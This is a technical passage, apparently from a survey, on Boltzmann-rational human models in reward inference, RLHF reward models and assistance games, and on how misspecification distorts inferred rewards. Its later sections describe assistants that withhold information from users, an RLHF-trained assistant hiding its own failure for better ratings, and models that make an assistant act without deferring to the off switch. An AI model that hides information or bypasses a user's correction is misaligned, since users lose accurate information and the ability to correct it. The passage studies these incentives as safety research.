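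*UNMASK* (2026) looks for such correlations automatically. In one part of RewardBench 2, a collection of human preferences for testing reward models, it found that length and formatting helped predict which answers people had rejected, without being set up to look for either. In another part, which covers following precise instructions, none of its 95 candidate features was significant. The method can't distinguish data with no shortcuts from data whose shortcuts its features can't express, and the robots have the same limitation.

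Language models can suggest further candidates. *From Weights to Words* (2026) uses them to look for aspects of people's preferences that automated feature discovery misses, and then learns individual preferences in terms of those aspects. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) uses the reward model itself, rather than a list of named features, to generate answers that it misjudges, which then become training data. Its search for these answers considers only the top five options at each step of writing. Allowing ten or more uncovered more bad answers that the model overrates but made the text less readable, so the paper kept the limit at five even though the search would miss some failures.

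## The Boltzmann-rational model of the human

Even when the true reward is among an assistant's hypotheses, the assistant can find it only by predicting how a person with each possible reward would behave. Most of the systems described so far make these predictions with the Boltzmann-rational human model. A person choosing from a set of options picks option c with probability

P(c | θ) = exp(β r(c; θ)) / Σ exp(β r(c′; θ))

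where the sum is over all the options. Here r(c; θ) is what the option is worth to someone with reward parameters θ. In a one-step choice, that is its reward. In longer tasks, designers use either the Q-value of the next action or the total reward of a whole plan.

The rationality coefficient β controls how strongly value affects the human's choices. If one of two options is better by 1, she picks it 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1, 88% at β = 2 and 99.3% at β = 5. With any number of options, she chooses uniformly at random when β = 0, and as β grows without limit, she always picks the best option, choosing evenly if several are tied.

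*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) points out that only the product of β and the scale of the reward can be inferred from choices, so a value of β is meaningless until that scale is fixed.

### Where the formula comes from

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce published the underlying choice rule in 1959. He assumed that the odds of picking one option over another don't depend on what else is available. If someone picks tea twice as often as coffee, she should still do so after juice is added to the menu, even if she picks both less often. This property, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), implies that every option has a fixed weight and that people choose in proportion to the weights. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) shows that if the weight is an exponential function of reward, the result is the Boltzmann model.

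Pitis explains why the function should be exponential. Suppose the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their values, and that A is better than B by 1 and B is better than C by 1. The odds of A over C are the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C, so doubling the gap has to square the odds. Among increasing functions, only an exponential keeps the odds consistent in this way for gaps of every size. At β = 2, a gap of 1 gives odds of 7.4 to 1 and a gap of 2 gives odds of 55 to 1. Pitis proposes these axioms as a standard for how an artificial agent should choose, so the proof is not evidence that people choose this way.

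Another justification applies when the designer doesn't know what kinds of mistakes a person makes. Suppose three options are worth 2, 1 and 0, and the designer knows only that the person's choices are worth 1.5 on average. The person might pick the best option three-quarters of the time and the worst one otherwise, or split their choices evenly between the best two. A designer who follows the principle of maximum entropy assumes neither pattern and uses the most spread-out distribution with the right average. Its probabilities are 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6%, which match the Boltzmann formula with β = 0.83. A lower average would give a lower β. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the formula this way for anyone whose choices fall short of the best by a given amount on average.

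Brian Ziebart and colleagues had already applied maximum entropy to whole routes in 2008, producing the MaxEnt model of drivers. The maximum-entropy argument for the Boltzmann model works only if the designer knows nothing else about the person's mistakes. If she knows, for example, that the person never looks at the bottom of a menu, the most spread-out distribution consistent with that knowledge is no longer the Boltzmann distribution.

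### Reward models and the two-option case

With only two options, the formula becomes

P(A over B) = exp(βr_A) / (exp(βr_A) + exp(βr_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

When the human chooses between two options, the Boltzmann-rational model is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Developers use it to fit the reward models in RLHF, adjusting the scores to make annotators' choices between pairs of answers as probable as possible. This method therefore assumes that annotators are Boltzmann-rational. Developers usually set the rationality parameter β to 1 and let training determine the scale of the scores, so if two answers' scores differ by 2, the model predicts that 88% of annotators will pick the higher-scoring one.

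Luce's axiom supports the formula less for choices between two options than for choices among more. As Pitis notes, with only two options there is no third to remove, so any increasing function of the gap between them satisfies the axiom.

Jeon and colleagues extend the formula to behaviour that doesn't look like a choice. The designer lists what the person could have done and works out what the robot would have done in each case. For example, if someone presses an off switch, the robot stands still from then on, and if she doesn't, it completes its planned movement. The robot can therefore treat a press as a choice of standing still over the planned movement and learn that its plan was bad, which may help it avoid similar plans later. The same method covers demonstrations, physical corrections, spoken instructions and the stated rewards in inverse reward design. But the person never sees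 the list of options, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong list can lead to worse inferences.

### What the model buys

Suppose an assistant considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under one, tea is worth 1 to its user and coffee is worth 0, and under the other the values are reversed. With β = 2, she picks tea with probability 0.88 if she prefers it and 0.12 if she prefers coffee. When she picks tea, the assistant's belief that she prefers it becomes

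(0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88

Each further choice of tea multiplies the odds by 7.4, and each choice of coffee divides them by 7.4. If she prefers tea but takes coffee by mistake, one more choice of tea cancels the error. A model with infinite β would treat each choice as proof that the chosen option is at least as good as every other, so a single mistake would permanently reduce the probability of the true hypothesis to zero. At any finite β, every option has a positive probability under every hypothesis, so no observation can rule out a hypothesis.

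The probabilities also change smoothly as θ changes, which lets a computer improve its estimate of the reward in small steps. A single number, β, replaces everything the designer would otherwise need to know about the person's mistakes. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, consider tractability the main reason researchers use simple models. They call for more realistic ones but accept that these will probably make learning harder.

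### How to count the options

The sum in the formula runs over every option, so the result depends on how the designer lists them. Suppose the coffee comes in three near-identical cups, and the designer lists each cup as a separate option. The table shows what the assistant concludes when the user picks tea:

| Options listed | Chance of tea if she prefers tea | Chance of tea if she prefers coffee | Belief that she prefers tea |
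|---|---|---|---|
| One tea, one coffee | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| One tea, three coffees | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| Three teas, one coffee | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.77 |

She made the same choice between the same drinks in every row. As the number of cups of coffee grew, the belief would approach 0.98. As the number of cups of tea grew, it would fall towards 0.5, because the model predicts that anyone choosing from endless cups of tea and one coffee will end up with tea.

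This problem follows from Luce's axiom. If each added cup of coffee has the same odds against tea as the first, then offering three cups instead of one triples the odds of choosing coffee over tea. The economist Gérard Debreu raised the objection in 1960, and it later became known through the example of a town that paints half its buses blue. Someone who was equally likely to take the car or the bus should not become more likely to take the bus because of the new paint.

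The number of options listed can also affect whether an assistant defers. Suppose a plan is worth either 1 or −1 to the user, the assistant is 90% sure it is good, and β = 2. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.80. If the user's only options are to press the off switch or do nothing, waiting for her decision is worth 0.78, so the assistant acts without her. If the designer lists three ways of leaving the switch alone, such as doing nothing, continuing to talk or looking away, waiting is worth 0.83 and the assistant defers. The longer list makes the model predict fewer mistaken presses, although the user is no more reliable.

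Lists like this arise in robotics. A robot arm can follow infinitely many paths. A path through open space has many close neighbours, while one through a narrow gap has few. Bobu and colleagues found that a robot using the Boltzmann model learns too little from a demonstration in a crowded region and too much from one in a sparse region, as in the table.

In an online test of the prediction, participants chose a path around an obstacle. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. Other participants saw one good path on the left and three similar ones on the right. If each path had kept its weight from the two-path case, only 23% should have gone left, but 41% did. The difference was significant, although only 37 people saw the four paths and the task was very simple.

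Their repair, called LESS, divides each option's weight by how many similar options there are:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′)

Here ξ is a path, R is its reward, and s measures how similar its features are to those of another path ξ′. Three identical coffees each get a third of their former weight, so the belief in the example returns to 0.88. LESS predicted that 47.5% of participants would still go left, a prediction that did not differ significantly from the result.

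LESS is not always better for inference. In simulations, it recovered the reward more accurately than the Boltzmann model when the demonstrations came from LESS, but less accurately when they came from the Boltzmann model. With a real robot arm, Bobu and colleagues had to use a sample of possible paths, and they checked how much the conclusions changed between samples. LESS was generally more consistent than the Boltzmann model when the robot learned from one person's demonstration, but less consistent with small samples when the robot learned from 12 people's demonstrations together. LESS also needs a suitable similarity measure. If the measure ignores something people use to tell options apart, LESS will treat different options as duplicates.

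Designers can also group the options. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* merges block placements that differ only by a turn or a shift, so that each meaningful move counts once. Merging works when the duplicates are exact. For near-duplicates, Pitis recommends the nested logit model, in which a person first picks a group of similar options and then one member of it. The designer still has to decide which options belong together. In Pitis's example, a language model chooses among 11 equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. The Boltzmann formula gives the paraphrases 91% of the probability, while the nested model gives them 61% if β is five times as high within groups as between them.

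Training on pairs of answers hides the problem, because a pair has no third option. In an example from *RLHF and IIA* (2023), annotators choose from four answers instead. Most prefer GPT-4's longer answers to GPT-3.5's shorter ones, but the trained reward model gives the shorter ones higher scores. To see how, suppose 70% of annotators prefer long answers and everyone sees three similar long answers and one short one. Each long answer gets about 23% of the choices and the short one gets 30%, so the formula gives the short answer the highest score.

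### What one number leaves out

The Boltzmann formula turns values into choices, but the designer decides which values go into it. This makes some omissions fairly easy to repair. If a person plans only a few steps ahead, the designer can compute the values with a short horizon, as in the Google Maps system. If she is teaching, the values can include how the assistant will respond to each action, as in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*.

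False beliefs need similar treatment, because someone who thinks a shop is open will walk there even if it is closed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies a person who is still finding out what she likes. She is Boltzmann-rational with respect to her current estimate of the reward, not the true one. The paper also assumes that the average error in her estimates shrinks to zero over time, because "Boltzmann rationality is not itself a model of learning or exploration". With a constant β, she would make the same proportion of mistakes forever.

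Systematic mistakes are harder to fix because the formula treats each error as independent of earlier ones. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone who walks to work by a longer route four days in a row. If the assistant already knows that she only wants to get to the office quickly, the Boltzmann model predicts the shortest route on the fifth day as confidently as on the first. Most people would predict the longer route, because she seems to have a habit of taking it.

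Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential to whole policies instead of single trips:

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

Here J(π) is the expected return of policy π. Good policies are still more likely than bad ones, but the assistant now has a belief about which policy a person follows and updates it as she acts. One trip by the longer route makes every policy that favours that route more likely. The space of policies is far too large to search directly, so the method trains a neural network that turns a list of random numbers into a policy. It then trains another network on thousands of simulated games to predict a person's next action from what she has done so far.

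They tested this on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players make and deliver soup. In all three kitchens, the ordinary Boltzmann model was no better than random at predicting what people did next. The new model was almost as accurate as one that had learned from recordings of other players, although it adapted to each person within a game of less than three minutes. A robot trained with the new model also cooperated better than one trained with the Boltzmann model, but that test used a simulated human partner. All the experiments used a known reward, so they don't show how well the new model infers what someone wants.

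A single β also can't describe someone who is good at some things and bad at others. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces it with β(s), which varies with the state of the world. A cook might have a high β at the stove and a low one when carrying plates through a narrow doorway. Because choices depend only on the product of β and reward, one person's choices can't show whether she is clumsy in the doorway or doesn't care about the plates. Lerner's method therefore learns from several people who share a goal but differ in skill. It recovered the correct values in a toy gridworld with simulated people, but Lerner did not run most of the planned experiments, including those that would have compared the model with real players.

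Lindner and El-Assady argue that models should also account for the person, the context and changes over time. A novice who can't demonstrate a task may still judge it well, a doctor may check an AI's advice more carefully than someone using a phone assistant does, and anyone may get tired. They offer research questions rather than a model. Adding each factor would mean the assistant had more to infer from the same behaviour.

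### Eight human models in Minecraft

The most direct evidence on how the choice of human model affects an assistance game comes from AssistanceZero, an assistant that helps people build houses in Minecraft. Laidlaw and colleagues built eight human models and compared them with real players. Two of the models used only the reward. One learned by PPO, with a bonus for varied behaviour that makes it approximately Boltzmann-rational, and the other planned with AlphaZero. Three more learned to imitate recorded players, and the last three used piKL, which searches for good actions but favours those to which the imitation model assigns high probability.

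The table shows the two reward-based models and the imitation and piKL models that used all the recordings. The other four used only half of them. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts people's actions, so lower is better:

| Human model | Cross-entropy, people building alone | Cross-entropy, people with an assistant | House built after 5 minutes | House built after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
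| PPO (approximately Boltzmann-rational) | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 91% |
| Real players | – | – | 42% | 95% |

Cross-entropy is the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the action a person took. A score of 1.89 corresponds to a typical probability of 15%, and a score of 12.23 to about one in 200,000. Giving equal probability to 20,000 actions would score 9.9, so the approximately Boltzmann-rational model did worse than guessing uniformly at random.

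This result depends on the choice of β as well as on the formula. Setting β to zero is the same as guessing, so a designer who fitted β to the recordings could always do at least as well as guessing. Pitis shows that Boltzmann-rational choices maximise expected value plus 1/β times their entropy, a measure of how varied they are. Laidlaw and colleagues gave entropy a weight of 0.03, which corresponds to a β of roughly 33 when a correct block is worth 1. At that β, an action worth a tenth of a block less than the best one is about 28 times less likely. The comparison therefore shows that people are far from this rational, but it doesn't show how well the formula would have predicted them with a lower β.

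The imitation model predicted single actions most accurately, but it built too slowly because its small errors accumulated. PiKL kept most of that accuracy and matched the speed of real players, partly because Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the setting that controls the balance between imitation and reward. With other values, piKL built 36% or 60% of the house in five minutes, and they chose one that came close to the human figure. PiKL also originally gave zero probability to any action its search had not tried, so a single unexpected action by a person would have made the cross-entropy infinite. They had to correct this problem, which the Boltzmann model never has.

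They then trained an assistant with each human model and tested each assistant with all eight models. The piKL models produced the best assistants overall, and the two reward-based models produced the worst. However, six of the eight human models had learned from the same recordings, which favoured assistants trained with those six. The later study with real people included only an AssistanceZero assistant trained with piKL, so it didn't test whether the choice of human model matters when the assistant works with real people.

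The recordings covered only 18 episodes from five people, so the results depended on careful training. Removing one standard safeguard against overfitting raised the imitation model's cross-entropy from 1.89 to 2.56. Hiding the player's previous action instead raised it to 2.40, which fits Laidlaw and Dragan's argument that past behaviour helps predict what people do next.

Imitation also requires data on how people behave around the assistant. An experienced human helped the player in half of the episodes, but people may respond differently to an AI that makes stranger mistakes. A designer can record those responses only after building the AI. With a Boltzmann-rational model, she can calculate a response to any assistant from the reward alone, though the prediction may be poor. The recordings also didn't include an off switch, so a model that only imitates them can't predict how reliably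 people would use one.

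## How errors in the human model become errors in the inferred reward

People never behave exactly as a human model predicts, so an assistant that infers someone's reward always relies on a model that is at least slightly wrong. If a nearly correct model reliably led to a nearly correct reward, designers could keep improving their models and expect better-aligned assistants. Some theorems show that a small error in the model can produce a large error in the reward, others show that the reward error stays small under certain conditions, and the experimental results are mixed. Much of the disagreement arises because some results concern the worst case and others the average case, and because they define a nearly correct reward differently.

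### When two rewards count as equivalent

An inferred reward can be accurate enough without having the same values as the true one. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) uses two tests. The weaker test is whether both rewards have the same best policies, and the stronger is whether they rank all policies in the same order. The difference matters when the best option isn't available. For example, if an assistant knows that its user likes tea best but wrongly infers that they prefer water to coffee, it will correctly serve tea when there is some, but will serve water instead of coffee when there isn't.

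Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when some combination of these changes turns one into the other:

- multiplying every reward by the same positive number;
- adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state (this is called potential shaping, and it amounts to paying a bonus on arrival and taking it back on departure);
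- moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward.

They then suppose that an IRL algorithm has unlimited data but a human model that may be wrong. The model is robust to an error if the reward the algorithm returns always passes the chosen test.

### Why the Boltzmann model tolerates some errors

The Boltzmann model passes the stronger test if its only error is a wrong β. Choices depend only on the product of β and the reward, so an assistant that assumes twice the true β infers rewards half as large, and the ranking stays the same. How much a working assistant benefits from this depends on how it estimates the reward. Skalse and Abate prove that the model fails this test with any other kind of error.

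Reward inference tolerates much larger errors in the human model if it only has to recover the best policy. The policy it recovers is correct as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. Suppose a user likes tea best, then coffee, then water, but the water is within easy reach, so she picks tea 50% of the time, water 30% and coffee 20%. An assistant that assumes β = 1 infers that tea is worth 0.92 more than coffee and that water is worth 0.41 more than coffee. It gets the order of water and coffee wrong, but it still serves tea because it ranks tea first.

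Reward inference that models the human as perfectly optimal isn't robust to any error in that model, even by the weaker standard. It treats every action a person takes as one of her best, so any change in the set of actions she takes changes the inferred reward. If she prefers tea but takes coffee by mistake 2% of the time, an algorithm with unlimited data infers that she likes them equally. If she likes them equally but always takes tea out of habit, it infers that she prefers tea. Inference fails the stronger standard even when the model is correct, because the choices of someone who always picks tea don't show whether she prefers coffee or water.

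### Small errors in the discount or the dynamics

All the standard models fail both tests if they are wrong about the discount factor or the effects of actions. Skalse and Abate found in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that a slightly wrong discount factor can lead to a reward that is more than slightly wrong. In 2023, they had presumed that the error in the reward would also be small.

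The later paper replaces the two tests with a distance between rewards, which ranges from 0 if they rank all policies alike to 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. For most pairs of unrelated rewards, the distance is close to 0.5. If the discount is wrong by any amount, no standard model can guarantee a distance below 0.5.

Suppose Ana and Ben each decide whether to go straight home or make a detour, and both use a discount of 0.90. Ana's detour gives a reward of −8 now and 10 on the next step, so it is worth −8 + 0.90 × 10 = 1 to her. Ben's gives −899 and then 1,000, so it is also worth 1, and both of them take the detour. Suppose also that the right discount for judging their interests is 0.89, and that the assistant wrongly assumes they use it too. At 0.89, the detour is worth 0.9 to Ana and −9 to Ben. The assistant can't tell them apart, so whatever reward it infers, it will give one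 of them bad advice. Making the two discounts closer doesn't remove the problem, because larger rewards and penalties can offset the smaller difference. For example, a detour that gives −8,999 and then 10,000 is worth 1 at a discount of 0.90 but −9 at 0.899.

A wrong model of the environment causes similar errors. In an example from Skalse and Abate, a person moves around a slippery grid, where trying to step right moves them right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function could give 1 for each of those three moves. Another could give -1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move. Both average 1, so they lead to the same behaviour on the slippery grid. On a grid without slipping, the first rewards moving right and the second penalises it.

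The same paper considers small errors of any kind in the observed behaviour. Suppose a user prefers tea and picks it 50.1% of the time, but a slight bias towards the nearer cup lowers this to 49.9%, which reverses the inferred ranking. This seems harmless if she is nearly indifferent, but a user with strong preferences and a very low β would make the same choices, and for her the reversal would be harmful. Skalse and Abate prove that no model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann model, can guarantee a distance below 1 under such errors, however small they are. Ruling out rewards close to zero doesn't help, because a reward can be large overall and still barely distinguish between actions.

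These are worst-case results, so a single pair of rewards is enough to break a guarantee. Ben's reward is unusual because it contains two enormous amounts that almost cancel, and an assistant that considers only simple rewards might never confuse him with Ana. Skalse and Abate show that if the true reward probably belongs to a restricted set, and the algorithm chooses from that set, any guarantee that holds within the set holds with the probability that the set contains the true reward. The designer must then choose a set narrow enough to exclude rewards like Ben's but wide enough to include the true one, which is the same difficulty that missing features caused.

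Learning the human model from the same behaviour doesn't avoid the problem. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a 2018 impossibility result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann. An algorithm that looks for the simplest combination of reward and human model will always have degenerate solutions available. For example, it could explain a sensible person as someone who wants the opposite of what she seems to want and always picks the option she wants least.

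### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging and one encouraging theorem. They measure the error in the human model by its KL divergence from the person's real behaviour. This is the average of log(true probability / predicted probability) over the actions she takes, and it is zero if the model is exact. They measure the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

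A discouraging theorem covers tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any human model and any recording of behaviour, one can construct a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as you like, but whose true reward parameters differ from the inferred ones by at least about half the width of the possible range. If the range is unlimited, the error can be arbitrarily large. The recording contains the actions this person was most likely to take, so the error doesn't depend on unusual behaviour.

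The proof starts from the model's predictions and adds a tall, extremely narrow spike of probability at each recorded action. The spikes appear only if the person has a particular reward, which is far from the one the assistant would infer. They are too narrow to change the divergence much, but they fall exactly on the recorded actions. There is no reason to expect a real person's biases to favor exactly the actions that get recorded, and Hong and colleagues consider the case unlikely in practice.

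The encouraging theorem gives an upper limit on the expected error:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[KL divergence]

Here θ* is the true reward parameter, θ̃ is the inferred one, and the average on the right is over the states the person visits. The theorem has two conditions:

- Under the person's true behaviour, exactly one value of θ makes the data most likely.
- For every action, the logarithm of its probability curves downwards as θ varies, at a rate of at least c. This has to hold for both the real person and the model, and is called strong log-concavity.

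Roughly, the second condition means that if raising θ makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. This is true of many choices but not all. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up is best if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

Suppose tea is worth 1 more than coffee to a user, and the assistant knows only that the difference is between −1 and 1. The assistant assumes β = 1, but her β is 0.85, so she picks tea 70% of the time instead of the 73% its model predicts. The KL divergence is 0.0023 and c is about 0.15, so the squared error is at most about 0.03. The assistant infers a difference of 0.85, so the squared error is 0.0225.

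This assistant has made no error by Skalse and Abate's standard, because 0.85 and 1 give the same ranking of the drinks. Conversely, if the true difference were 0.01 and the assistant inferred −0.01, the squared error would be tiny but the ranking would be reversed. Skalse and Abate criticise the theorem for this reason. They also object that behaviour seldom identifies a unique reward, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish when strong log-concavity holds.

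The limit can also be too loose to be useful. When people choose almost perfectly, their choices hardly change with θ, so c is close to zero. If the difference between tea and coffee could be as large as 5, the factor 2/c would be at least 300. Hong and colleagues also give a limit on the divergence that a wrong discount can cause, which is proportional to the error in the discount. In one of their test environments, with five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount of 0.98, an error of 0.01 would allow a divergence of up to 500, which is far too large to guarantee anything about the reward.

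Their experiments are more reassuring than these numbers, because in every case a small divergence between the human model and the simulated person led to a small error in the inferred reward. In three small gridworlds, the simulated person chose between a nearby reward of 1 and a distant reward of 3, with lava in the way and a 30% chance of slipping. These simulated people either underestimated the slipping or cared too little about the future. In a version of the game Lunar Lander, they either misjudged the engine's power or had not finished learning to fly.

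Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then mixed this imitation into a model of a near-optimal player, and the inferred reward improved as the imitation's share grew. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the improved models contained more of the policy that generated the data, and designers don't have that policy to mix in.

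Each of these tasks also had only one unknown number, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad. Ana and Ben differ in two numbers that compensate for each other, which can't happen in a task with one unknown. The experiments therefore show that inference can be stable when the designer has already fixed almost everything about the reward, but not that it stays stable as the reward gets more complex.

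### Mistaking short-sightedness for a preference

Reward inference can also be poor on average if the human model has the wrong kind of bias. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with several biases, including short-sightedness, optimism, loss aversion and an exaggerated sense of control. They compared how well a robot inferred the reward when it knew the bias with how well it did when it treated everyone as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. The wrong assumption made inference so poor that the robot would often have been better off ignoring the person and keeping its prior.

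Suppose a reward of 1 is nearby and another reward, equally likely to be worth 0 or 4, is further away. A person who plans only a few steps ahead takes the nearby reward without considering the other. The robot assumes she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. If the distant reward were worth 4, such a person would make this choice about once in ten trillion times (ignoring discounting). The robot therefore becomes almost certain that the distant reward is worth nothing to her, even if it is actually worth 4. If it had ignored her choice, it would still have given each value a probability of one half.

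In many cases, the robot did better than with the Boltzmann model if its model of the human included the right type of bias, even with the wrong strength. It could do better even when it confused two forms of short-sightedness, a fixed planning horizon and a steep discount. Skalse and Abate's theorem rules out any guarantee for a model with the wrong discount, but in these simulations such a model was still a clear improvement on one that ignored short-sightedness.

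Chan and colleagues also found that a biased person can reveal more about their reward than a rational one, if the robot models the bias correctly. They simulated a driver who wanted to merge into traffic and had one of four possible rewards. If she planned seven steps ahead, she merged in much the same way under all four, and the robot learned almost nothing. If she planned only three steps ahead and cared a lot about speed, she tried to overtake by driving off the road. Her behaviour then gave the robot about half the information it needed to identify her reward.

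Random errors can help in the same way. A perfectly rational person always picks tea, whether it is better than coffee by 1 or by 3. With β = 1, she picks tea 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and 95% when it is 3, so how often she picks coffee shows how strongly she prefers tea. But these benefits depend on the robot knowing the person's bias, which the simulations provided. With a real user, no one tells the assistant whether she went off the road because she was short-sighted or because she enjoys it.

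### Options the person never considered

A robot can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shop that sells two packs of peanuts. A shopper notices only the expensive one because it has flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that thinks she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

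Freedman and colleagues tested several versions of this mistake on four grids with lava and a goal. A simulated person gave the best demonstration available to her, and the robot interpreted it using a different list of options. The table shows how much reward the robot lost on average, compared with a robot that knew her real options. A negative number means that the mistake helped:

| Could the person give the best demonstration? | Robot's list, compared with her real options | Average loss |
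|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too short | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too long | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, some added | −0.001 |
| No | Too long | 0.23 |
| No | Some missing, some added | 2.06 |

The top two rows have opposite signs because swapping the person's list with the robot's turns a harmful mistake into an equally helpful one, provided she would give the same demonstration from either list. Freedman and colleagues prove that if both arrangements are equally likely, the expected loss is zero.

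In the bottom row, the robot can come to believe the opposite of what the person wants. Suppose she dislikes lava and long trips, but can demonstrate only two paths, both 20 steps long. One crosses five lava squares and the other six, so she picks the one with five. The robot's model of her options omits the path with six and wrongly includes a 10-step path across two lava squares and a 12-step path across none. Of the three paths in the model, hers has the most lava and the most steps. Liking either lava or long trips could explain her choice, and liking both would explain it best, so the robot's belief shifts towards her liking both. In the worst case, the loss was 24.7.

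Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should favour longer lists. If the robot's list includes everything the person could do, it usually contains something worse than her choice, which limits how far the inference can go wrong. But their most realistic test shows that a long list can still do harm. The simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, because people tend to think of a goal as the place to finish. The robot's list also included a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The robot wrongly inferred that she had rejected this path, and lost 0.67 as a result.

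The same mistake could undermine correction. Suppose an assistant thinks its plan is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 to its user, and it models her choices with β = 2. If she doesn't press the off switch, the assistant becomes 88% sure that the plan is good. But if she never noticed the switch, her inaction is not evidence about the plan, and the assistant should remain 50% sure.

### People who teach and people who don't

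An assistant can also misjudge whether a person is trying to teach it. Malik and colleagues tested this in their cooking game, with three ingredients and four recipes. They varied whether the simulated human taught, whether she was perfectly rational or Boltzmann-rational, and which kind of human the robot expected. The results are averages over the robot's different expectations:

| Simulated human | Correct recipe |
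|---|---|
| Teaches, rational or Boltzmann-rational | Above 90% |
| Doesn't teach, rational | About 70% |
| Doesn't teach, Boltzmann-rational | About 40% |

Noise made little difference when the human taught, but lowered performance by about 30 percentage points when she didn't. A likely reason is that a teaching human's actions clearly distinguish the recipes, so the robot still has plenty of evidence even if she occasionally slips.

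The averages don't separate the loss caused by a mismatch between the robot's expectations and the human's behaviour from the loss caused by the behaviour being less informative. Both are problems for a designer who relies on the jointly optimal solution, because real users may not try to teach the robot. The robot that solves its game in one round has the same weakness with people who don't know its signals.

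### When a noisy human gives the assistant a reason to hide information

In the cases so far, a wrong human model has led to a wrong reward. A human model can also affect what an assistant chooses to show its user, even if the model is right and the assistant knows exactly what she wants. This is relevant to the claim that an assistant in an assistance game gains nothing by deceiving her.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) begins with an example in which an assistant installs software on a remote machine. The installation works half the time, and the assistant can choose whether to turn on error messages. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns a reward of 1 if the software is there and loses 2 if it isn't. Without the messages, her best choice is not to run it, for a reward of 0. With them,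 she runs it only when the installation has worked, for an average reward of 0.5. The assistant shares her reward, so it turns the messages on even though they may reveal its own failure. An assistant trained with RLHF could instead earn better ratings by hiding the failure.

The result can change if the user is Boltzmann-rational. Suppose she has to choose between two settings for a command. One is better than the other, by either 1 or 7, and all four combinations are equally likely. The assistant can show her the full manual, which says which setting is better and by how much, or a summary that says only which is better. With the summary, she knows that the better setting is worth 4 more on average. Her expected reward is:

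| β | Full manual | Summary only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.71 | 3.52 |
| 1 | 3.86 | 3.93 |
| 2 | 3.94 | 4.00 |
| No mistakes | 4 | 4 |

At β = 1, a user who learns from the manual that the difference is only 1 picks the wrong setting 27% of the time. If she has read only the summary, she assumes the difference is always 4 and picks the wrong setting less than 2% of the time, so the assistant does better by withholding the manual.

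In this example, the incentive appears only when β is above about 0.77, so it is absent when people make the most mistakes. At lower values, the manual mainly helps her get the high-stakes choices right. Once β passes the threshold, she gets those right anyway, and the manual mostly makes her careless about the low-stakes ones. Emmons and colleagues prove that for every finite β there is some game in which the best assistant interferes with what the user sees, even if neither has private information.

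They call this interference instead of deception because a user who knows the assistant's policy doesn't end up with false beliefs. She knows she is reading a summary and is less certain about the stakes. A real user might not know that the assistant had a manual to show her. If she takes what she sees at face value, the assistant can have a reason to make her think the stakes are always high.

The incentive to interfere arises only when the user can't see everything relevant and the assistant controls part of what she sees. The original assistance game excludes it because both players see the whole state. If the user is perfectly rational and the assistant has no private information, there is always an optimal pair of policies without interference. If the assistant does have private information, it may need to interfere even with a rational user. For example, an assistant that knows which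 versions of a program will work, but can't send messages, might hide the others. If the user always picks whatever is immediately best for her, the assistant might also disguise the options to find out what she prefers. Letting the two communicate freely removes both reasons to interfere. It doesn't remove the incentive to withhold the manual, because in that example neither has anything private to communicate.

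A wrong β leaves the inferred ranking of policies intact, but it can therefore still harm the user by changing what the assistant shows her. If the assistant assumes that β is 1 when it is really 0.5, it will withhold the manual and lower her expected reward from 3.71 to 3.52, even though it has her preferences exactly right.

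## A single reward estimate in place of a distribution

Many working systems keep a point estimate of θ instead of a distribution over it. This takes much less computation, and the assistant often performs just as well. But it removes the uncertainty that the off-switch argument depends on.

### Three estimates from one choice

Designers mostly choose among three point estimates:

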